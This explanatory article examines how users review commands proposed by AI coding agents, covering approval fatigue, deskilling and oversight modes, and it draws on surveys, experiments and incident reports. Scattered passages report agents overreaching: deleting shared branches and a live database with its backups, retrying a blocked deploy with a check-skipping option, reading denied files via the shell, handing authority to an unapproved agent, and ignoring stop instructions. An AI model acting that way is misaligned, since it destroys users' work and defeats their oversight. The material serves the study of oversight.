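# Reviewing commands written by AI agents: effects on the user's skill and control

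## What is a user asked to do when an agent proposes a command?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands and editing files, as well as answering in text. A command is an instruction that a computer carries out, such as a line typed into a terminal, the text window that programmers and administrators use to operate a machine. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot to install software, move files, run tests and publish new versions of websites, tasks for which they once typed the commands themselves.

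A wrong command can wipe a folder or publish a password, so most agents can stop before an action and ask the user to allow it, a request called a permission prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agents on the market in April 2026 and found that 15 use these prompts. The user's role is to review, which means reading a proposed or finished action closely enough to judge whether it should stand. A user who clicks "yes" without doing so has approved the action without reviewing it. People disagree about how years of answering these prompts affect users, and about how much care users should take when they answer.

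### One session, step by step

In a hypothetical session, a user opens Claude Code in the folder of a small web project, using Manual mode, in which the program asks for approval before most actions. She tells the agent to fix the login page, which has stopped working. The agent starts by listing the folder and reading a few files. It does this without a prompt because Anthropic has built in a set of commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and runs freely. These include `ls`, which lists a folder, and `cat`, which prints a file.

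Next the agent proposes to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a request that names a tool and gives the text of a command. Claude Code, an ordinary program that sits between the model and the machine, checks the request against the user's rules. No rule covers this one, so a box appears on the screen with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and a question about whether she wants to proceed. Three of her four options approve the command. She can approve it, approve it and stop all further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer, or say no.

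She picks the plain "yes". Claude Code runs the tests and passes the output, say two failures, back to the model, which uses it to propose an edit to one file. The proposed edit brings up another prompt. This repeats until the tests pass and the agent reports that the login page works again.

A real task can require many approvals. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. A reporter for Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried the default approvals in Microsoft's editor VS Code, where the user chooses "Allow" or "Skip". The agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including once for every repeat of a word count.

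### What the text of a command gives away

How much the user learns from the box depends on the command. A user who knows that `rm` means "remove" can see that `rm notes-old.txt` will delete that file, and can decide whether she still wants it.

A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can see only that Python will run a script called `setup.py`. The script might install a library, but it might also delete her documents or send her saved passwords to a stranger, and the command would look the same. To review it, she has to open the script and any other scripts it calls. The same is true of `npm test`, which looks harmless but runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under the name "test".

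The user reads the agent's description before the command, but it is a weak guide because the agent wrote it. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic removes the agent's prose and descriptions from the input to its automatic reviewer so that the agent's wording cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision.

Claude Code's permission rules do not cover what happens inside a script either. A user can forbid Claude Code to read a certain file, but Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that such a rule does not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic also points out that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can write. It recommends a sandbox, where the operating system limits what an agent's actions can reach, whatever the text of the command.

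### Other forms of oversight

In current versions of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews many actions in the user's place. New users therefore no longer start by approving each action, the form of oversight most people picture, but they can still switch to manual mode.

A user can set a standing rule that allows or prohibits a whole group of commands. According to Microsoft, a user of VS Code can make an approval last for the current session, for the project or for all future sessions. Claude Code saves a rule about a shell command with the project and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that project. Standing approvals spare the user many interruptions, but she is approving commands before they are written, and a rule can allow more than it appears to. For example, `devbox` is a tool that runs other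 commands inside a prepared environment, so a rule that allows everything beginning with `devbox run` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the contents of the current folder. Claude Code checks prohibitions before permissions, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission.

Some users let the agent run, watch the commands and their output, and step in when something looks wrong. In Claude Code, the user can add a prohibition while the agent is working, and it takes effect from the agent's next action. In auto mode, the user can also type an instruction such as "don't push" (do not upload the changes to the shared copy), which the reviewing model treats as a reason to block commands that violate it. Anthropic warns that such an instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Watching helps only if the user can catch a harmful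 step in time or easily undo it.

Users can also review an agent's work after it is done. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits without asking, meant for people who prefer to read the changes afterwards with `git diff`, a command that prints the lines that differ from the last saved version. For program code, reviewing afterwards is often more sensible because the user sees the whole change at once. But `git diff` is a poor check on everything else. The same mode lets the agent delete files inside the project folder, and `git diff` doesn't show the deletion of a file that the user never put under version control. It also doesn't show a message the agent has already sent to a colleague.

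An automatic reviewer takes the user out of most individual decisions. In Anthropic's auto mode, reads and most edits inside the project folder go through, the user's own rules still apply, and a second model judges most of what remains, blocking actions that go beyond the request or look dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode resumes prompting the user. Anthropic tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Codex offers a similar reviewer, but OpenAI says approval requests still go to the user by default. OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. It says a command that stays within the sandbox's limits runs without review by the user or the automatic reviewer, and approval comes up only when the agent needs to go beyond those limits.

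Finally, a user can turn the checks off. In GitHub Copilot's command-line version, the `--allow-all` option (alias `--yolo`) gives the agent access to every tool, file path and web address. Anthropic's equivalent skips nearly all prompts, and the company recommends using it only on an isolated machine where the agent can't do any damage.

In practice these forms overlap, and the setting on the screen does not always show which one is in use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They conclude that frequent prompts can create the "appearance" of control while the user's actual control shrinks. Wang and colleagues report that no product in their sample left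 a model to judge what the user intended. That is hard to reconcile with auto mode, whose reviewing model must constantly make this judgement.

### What a user can lose

Complaints about agents and skill tend to run four different losses together. A person can suffer one of them and be spared the rest.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An administrator used to know that `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` removes temporary files, while `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` removes everything, because `find` processes its instructions from left to right. After two years of leaving such commands to an agent, she doesn't notice anything wrong with the second version.

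Skill formation is learning a skill for the first time, and it can fail without the person losing any skill they already had. For example, if a student has worked with an agent since his first week and never learned what `find` does, he has no earlier knowledge of it to brush up.

Comprehension is understanding of a particular piece of code or system. An engineer may write excellent scripts and still not know which folders her company's nightly backup includes, because an agent wrote the backup script and she only skimmed it. Her general skill is intact, and she could learn what she is missing by studying the script for an afternoon.

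Control is the user's ability to foresee, refuse, correct and, where needed, replace what the agent does. Some people call this the user's agency. An expert can lose control without losing any skill or comprehension. For example, if she turns off the approval prompts, she may see the agent start to delete the wrong files but be unable to stop it before they are gone.

### Read, recognise, refuse

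A permission prompt stops a bad command only if the user reads the command, recognises the fault and refuses, and these steps can each fail for different reasons.

Users read commands less carefully when they are in a hurry or have already approved many others. The decline in attention over repeated approvals is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code.

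Recognition fails when the user does not know what the command does, or when she knows but misses how it differs from her request. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and it can exist on the user's own machine or on the server that her colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out the ones that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only her own. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. A user could understand every word of such a command and still approve it without noticing the overreach.

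Refusing a command also takes a little effort. In Claude Code, a "no" without a reason usually ends the agent's turn, and the user then has to say what she wants instead. If she types a reason with the "no", the agent continues and takes the reason into account, but a vague unease about a long command is hard to put into words.

Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose a user reads half of the bad commands that reach her, recognises the fault in 60% of those she reads, and refuses 90% of those whose fault she has recognised. The share she stops is then

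0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

or 27 in every hundred. Now let her skill decline until she recognises only 30% of the faults she reads. The product falls to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135, and she stops 13 or 14. To get back to 27 by effort alone, she would have to read every single command. Past that point effort cannot help her, because a person who recognises three faults in ten will never stop more than three in ten, however conscientious she is. The calculation also leaves out every bad command that never produces a prompt, because a standing rule covered it or an automatic reviewer let it pass.

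### The two arguments

The first argument is that relying on an agent erodes the user's skill. People learn to tell a good command from a bad one by writing commands, getting them wrong and repairing the damage. An agent takes over that work and leaves them only the reading. As they write less, they become worse at recognising bad commands and more likely to approve whatever the agent proposes, until they can no longer correct or run the machines without help.

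A user who chooses to give an agent access to private files and colleagues' work is responsible for what it does there. Anthropic told users in an August 2026 version of its security documentation, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". A user who doesn't understand a command can still look it up, ask what it does or reject it.

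## How closely do people read what they approve?

Users have to read a command before they can look it up or reject it, and there is reason to doubt that many do. Anthropic reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, which suggests that people approve commands without reading them, though very careful users might approve just as many.

### What an approval rate leaves open

If 70 of 1,000 prompts propose something the user wouldn't want, a perfect reader refuses those 70 and approves the other 930, an approval rate of 93%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 70 prompts at random has the same approval rate. But because only 7% of the prompts are bad, about 5 of her refusals (70 × 0.07 = 4.9) block an unwanted action, and the other 65 unwanted actions go ahead.

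In general, let *b* be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, *c* the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Then

*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = 0.07

Anthropic has published only the number on the right side of the equation. How well users review is measured by *c*, which could be anything from zero to one without knowing *b* and *f*. But if 20% of prompts deserved refusal, the equation implies that users stopped at most 7 of every 20 bad ones.

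The true share of bad prompts is probably far below 20%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reader who refuses only dangerous commands would then approve 99.9% of prompts, just 0.1 percentage points less than a user who approves everything. On that assumption, most real refusals have nothing to do with danger. The user may just dislike the agent's approach.

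The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may propose fewer things that users object to.

Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing plans with single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, against 3% of single actions, so they are willing to say no when they engage with what they are shown. However, a plan is in ordinary language and covers many choices, which gives users more to dislike, and a user who rejects one may only want a detail changed. Some of the gap would exist even if everyone read every command.

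Approval rates also exclude every command that never produced a prompt, so the 97% covers only prompts that users had not already switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

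### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic measured directly how many bad commands people stop by planting some. It worked through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

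Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, whereas even the hypothetical user in the previous section stopped 27 in 100. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable. This suggests that most testers missed it because they didn't read closely, not because they couldn't recognise it, though the results don't separate the two explanations.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the planted commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

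The 13.6% figure may not apply to programmers doing their own work, for two reasons. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own product, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval couldn't damage their own files. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and these testers still let 86% of the dangerous commands through. The result is strong evidence that someone can approve a plainly dangerous command while clicking through prompts as usual, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens when the user's own work is at stake.

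### What users say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Some said they look at only one part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

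They also read some requests more carefully than others. About three quarters (76.6%) check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Fewer (30.8%) are more careful at work than on personal projects. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention. A user who approves 50 folder listings without reading them but stops to check a deletion has reviewed the one command that could hurt her, although her approval rate would make her look careless. The habit fails when the deletion is inside a script with an ordinary name, because a user who skims for alarming words will miss it.

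People tend to overrate their own diligence, and the survey shows signs of this. While 70.1% said they generally pay close attention to permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Similarly, 73.0% said they fully understand what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have grown less careful is an underestimate. They also cite an eye-tracking study of people reviewing AI-written code, which found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

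The sample could also distort the results. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and they warn that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer. Such people might read more than most, or they might be the most irritated by prompts.

A smaller group reported reading much less carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 agent users about their habits before they tried a system meant to reduce permission prompts. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. With so few people, the true share of careful readers in the population they came from could be anywhere from about 5% to about 45%. The larger survey's 47.7% is just above that range.

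All of these self-reports are hard to reconcile with the results for the planted commands. If 47.7% of the testers had read every prompt and recognized the dangerous commands, the group would have refused at least 47.7% of those commands, but it refused only 13.6%. People are probably more careful on their own machines than paid testers are, and those who say "I read carefully" are probably also describing what they intend to do rather than what they usually do.

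Users who don't read prompts may still want to have them. In the survey, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. Salerno and colleagues point to a similar result in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants could set rules for an agent in advance and chose "ask" for most of them. These preferences don't show whether asking stops overreach.

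### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints show what happens when review fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users post bug reports. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, and the rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

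Zhong and colleagues assigned each report every cause that applied. They traced 168 at least partly to the model's mistakes and 218 to the program that runs the model's commands. User review contributed to 105, a little over a third. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. A few reports fall into both groups.

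In these reports, user review most often failed because there was no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues argue that the prompts themselves drove users to turn them off. A user who faces hundreds of requests in a session may prefer risking an accident to answering them all. One user of the code editor Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

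We can't tell from these reports how often review fails. A user who reads a bad command and refuses it has nothing to complain about, so she doesn't report it on GitHub. There is also no count of the sessions in which people approved everything and lost nothing. The reports do show that both kinds of failure happen outside the laboratory, and that a more attentive user could not have prevented all of them, because some prompts hid important information.

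### Why attention falls

People respond less to a signal the more often it recurs, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers observed it long before AI agents existed. According to Salerno and colleagues, studies of Android permissions found that users paid limited attention to them and understood them poorly, and research on security warnings found that repeated exposure reduces attention. Citing earlier work, Wang and colleagues write that people click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. That figure is unlikely to hold for every browser, since other studies found that how a warning is presented changes how people respond.

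An agent's prompts make the problem harder. A phone app asks for access to a protected resource, such as the camera, and the user can learn what each request means. An agent writes new commands as it works, and the user has to judge what each one would do and whether it fits the task. Yet the prompts all have the same box and buttons. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing request after request that looked alike.

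Bad commands are also rare, which makes careful reading a poor bargain for the individual user. Suppose that one command in a thousand is harmful, that reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, and that a reader catches 60% of the harmful ones. Each careful reading then has a 0.0006 chance of preventing harm. It pays for itself only if the average harmful command would cost more than

15 ÷ 0.0006 = 25,000 seconds

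or about seven hours of the user's time. An unwanted edit to a project with good backups costs a few minutes, so skipping the prompt is the sensible choice. A deletion of the only copy of a year's photographs is another matter, and the user doesn't know in advance which kind of harm is coming. This may be why so many people save their attention for writes and deletions, where harm is both likelier and more expensive.

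The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how attention and skill can affect each other. If the user's knowledge fades until she catches only 30% of harmful commands, the break-even loss doubles to about 14 hours. She then has less reason to read, and if she reads less, she gets less practice. The first argument predicts this kind of decline, but the approval data don't show that it occurs.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. Habituation also leads to quick approvals, but it comes from the number of prompts rather than the agent's good record. A better agent that asks less often should produce less habituation but more complacency. In the survey, 31.8% said they step back once an agent has performed reliably. Either effect could explain the decline among Anthropic's testers, because someone who has answered 50 prompts has usually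 also watched the agent do 50 reasonable things.

Some commands are hard to read even when the user isn't tired. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it requested approval for a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for the new word. Only the replacement, a short instruction beginning with `sed -i`, changed anything. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which overwrites files in place, so a user who wanted to get past the prompt could have approved later edits to other files as well. Few people will take a minute to work out a command like this 40 times a day, though many could.

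Deadlines also make people read less closely. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided "I'm not going to read anything", then tested the result and shipped it. Another pointed out that an agent loses its speed advantage if the user must click every ten seconds. People adopt agents largely to save time, so they normally review under time pressure. Agents display their reasoning to help users follow their work, but 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading it because of time, tiredness or the amount of it.

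### When the volume of work grows

Answering a permission prompt takes seconds, but the same pressure appears in code review, which is slower and more deliberate. Programmers usually submit finished changes as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues read before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

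By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues also separated reviews with a human-written comment from silent approvals. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close reading and to have approved most of the extra work without it. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the code probably didn't need so much less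 comment, since the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 over the same period.

Complacency about AI doesn't explain the change very well. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The change apparently happened because reviewers had too much work of every kind.

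The company saw no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Defenders of lighter review can fairly cite these results. Comments fell by almost half without a rise in the undo rate, so perhaps many comments had never prevented serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. But the undo rate misses security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but that nobody at the company understands. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they studied a single company with generous AI budgets.

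### Do experienced users watch instead?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable reading of skipped prompts than the evidence above, in which they count as lapses. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

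Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A beginner approves each step, so she rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, a user who turns off the prompts is using her attention more effectively. Salerno and colleagues' survey gives this view some support, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work.

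However, the rise in interruptions is weaker support than it looks. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt. Once she turns prompts off, she has to correct it mainly by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she corrected the agent less often overall. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together.

Counting interruptions by turn can also mislead, because some turns contain more commands than others. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 5 commands each and she interrupts 5% of her turns. She makes one interruption per 100 commands. An experienced user whose turns contain 20 commands each, and who interrupts 9% of them, makes only 0.45 interruptions per 100 commands. It is uncertain how much this distorts the real figures. The very longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026,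 to over 45 minutes, but the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common reasons is that the user saw a dangerous action coming. People seem to interrupt mostly to get better work out of the agent, which takes a different kind of attention from catching a bad deletion.

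The experienced users are an unusual group as well. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who like to delegate may be the ones who stay that long. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That fits the explanation that people step in less because the agent needs less help, and it fits less well with the idea that experience makes people more active supervisors.

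Both descriptions probably fit some users. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Anthropic's two trends are averages over many people, so the users who turned off the prompts may not be the ones who interrupt. To distinguish users who watch from those who have stopped looking, researchers would need to plant another command, this time in a session without prompts, and count how many experienced users stop it before it finishes.

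## Does approving each step keep the user in control?

A user who reads every prompt may still not be in control. A yes/no prompt gives her only one of the four parts of control, the power to refuse. The other three are the ability to foresee what the agent will do, to correct the result, and to replace the agent by getting the work done another way. These depend mostly on things outside the prompt.

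### What a yes or no can do

An approval prompt shows the command the agent wants to run now, but not the ones that will follow, and a command such as `python3 setup.py` reveals little about its effects. The user also can't count on the agent to tell her afterwards if a command did harm. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm, and in 68% of those that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

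An approval prompt is no use once a command has done damage. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from the harm, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved damage that was at least partly permanent. Agents can be poor at repairing their own damage. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success, and its next commands lost the files, which it couldn't restore. In another of Vanlightly's cases, the user had the knowledge or luck to go against the advice he had received and recover his data with a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state).

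A user can refuse an agent's proposals more freely if she can do the work herself, because refusing then only means spending some time on it. If she can't, refusing may stop the project, so she is under pressure to accept the next proposal whether or not she understands it. In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker suggests studying how easily people can take back control after delegating it. An approval rate can't measure this, because a user who could take over tomorrow and one who depends on the agent may approve equally often.

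### Permission without intention

People can permit things they never intended. A user who asks an agent for a working login page intends that result, but the agent chooses the steps. Her approval of a step doesn't show whether she wants it done or only failed to see a reason to object.

Anthropic built this distinction into the automatic reviewer for Claude Code. Its instructions are to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. The reviewer still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent tried a dangerous action that went beyond its task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it counted a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) as consent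 to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy.

People can easily make the same mistake. A user who asked for a cleanup sees a command that looks like one and approves it. But the 52 cases are also evidence for approval prompts. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone had flagged it afterwards, so at least some users noticed overreach and stopped it.

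An agent can also pass the user's permission to another agent that the user never approved. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an analysis of an attack on Cline, a coding agent. According to the analysis, a developer had authorised Cline to act for him, and the compromised Cline passed that authority to a second agent that he had never evaluated or agreed to.

### Refusing a command or refusing an approach

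Rejecting a command stops only that command, and the agent may reach the same result with another. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a check blocked an agent from deploying new software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent could use the shell to get round limits on its built-in file tools, for instance by printing a file with `cat` after the program had denied the agent permission to read it. These cases involved automatic checks, but a user who reviews commands faces the same difficulty. If she refuses `rm -r photos` and later sees `python3 tidy.py`, she has to work out that the script might delete the same folder.

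To refuse the whole approach, the user has to reject the plan, set a rule or explain her objection. Explaining is the easiest of these and the least reliable. Zhong and colleagues counted 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction was lost during a long session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

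A standing rule such as "never delete anything" gives firmer control than approving each step because a program enforces it, and it rules out any approach that involves deletion before the agent proposes one. Yan's experiment tested whether people who could write such rules would stop more overreach by the agent than people who approved each action.

### A simulated day with an overreaching assistant

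Yan recruited people who did not work in software and analysed the results of 113 of them. Participants supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day, with email in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The descriptions of the actions were in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved.

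Participants used one of three systems. With per-action approval, they allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automated review, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

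| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach let through | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 148 of 245 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Per-action approval stopped the most overreach, but it still let through about 40%, or nearly three of the seven overreaching actions per person. After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added some participants to the standing-rules group later, without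 random assignment, but excluding them widened the gap to 25 points.

The rules did little because participants mostly left decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and the other 15 ran under "allow". The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the tasks required. Participants didn't know what the assistant would propose, so their caution about "never" was reasonable. Even for private information, where every proposed action turned out to be overreach, only 10 of 35 participants chose "never".

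Automated review also left the decisions about overreach to people, because Yan's model could allow an action or refer it to the participant but couldn't block it. Across all three groups, a person approved 371 of the 386 overreaching actions that went ahead. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, as those with automated review answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach.

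People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Part of the difference is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for an action weren't asked about it. But if they had been asked and had refused all 31 times, the approval rate would still have been 58% (133 of 230). Yan's data don't show what caused the rest. Perhaps people who had already chosen "ask" felt they had dealt with the risk.

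Some of these approvals may have been good decisions, because Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant liked the idea. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and decides to buy it has used the prompt as intended. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants allowed 66 of 204 overreaching actions, or 32%.

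Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants with standing rules said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. The assistant later asked 56 times about an overreaching action of a kind the participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have gone along with the assistant. Participants in all three groups still rated their sense of control highly, with no reliable difference between groups.

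The 40% figure may not hold for programmers reviewing commands. Participants had no money or messages at risk, had read that there were no right or wrong answers, and spent only about 11 minutes on the session, all of which could have made them readier to approve actions than they would be in real life. On the other hand, programmers face far longer sessions and commands that are much harder to understand than "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". Yan's participants could easily foresee what each action would do and could refuse it with one click, yet they still allowed much of the overreach. Clearer prompts alone therefore probably wouldn't stop overreach.

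Anthropic had a model grade any harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm was on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Unlike Yan's model, auto mode can block an action itself, which may explain why it compares better here. The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, because flagged sessions are unusual and people may keep manual approval for riskier work. The 6.3% figure is better evidence that manual approval doesn't prevent all serious overreach in real sessions.

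### Overreach at work

Different parts of the user's control were at risk in the cases from Anthropic's internal log. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone approved the commands, so the question is what a user could have done if asked to approve them.

When the agent deleted branches on the shared server after a request to "clean up old branches", the main problem was that the user didn't foresee what the command would do. In Git, the program that manages branches, `git branch -D old-login` deletes the user's own copy of a branch and `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes the one on the server. A user who knows both commands can spot the difference and refuse the server deletion, but one who checks only that the command deletes old branches will approve either. She may be able to restore the branch if a colleague still has a copy, but she may first have to find out whose work it was.

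Another agent attempted migrations on a production database, the live one that customers use. A migration changes how a database is organised, and programmers normally try it on a test copy first. The command is often the same for both databases, because the address is stored in a settings file or the terminal's environment. A user could therefore understand the migration without realising that it would change the live data. If it went wrong, she would need a recent backup to correct it.

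In a third case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the user knew the name or number of her own job, she could have refused a wrong match. Otherwise she would have been guessing if she approved, and might have cancelled a colleague's job, which she had no right to do.

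Sometimes the user gets no chance to refuse. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes how Jer Crane, who was building a small software company, PocketOS, gave an agent a routine task in a practice environment. When a credential didn't work, the agent used one it found in an unrelated file, then deleted the company's live database and its backups. Nobody had approved the deletion. It took nine seconds, so someone watching the screen would have had very little time to understand it and stop it.

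### A command the user agreed to

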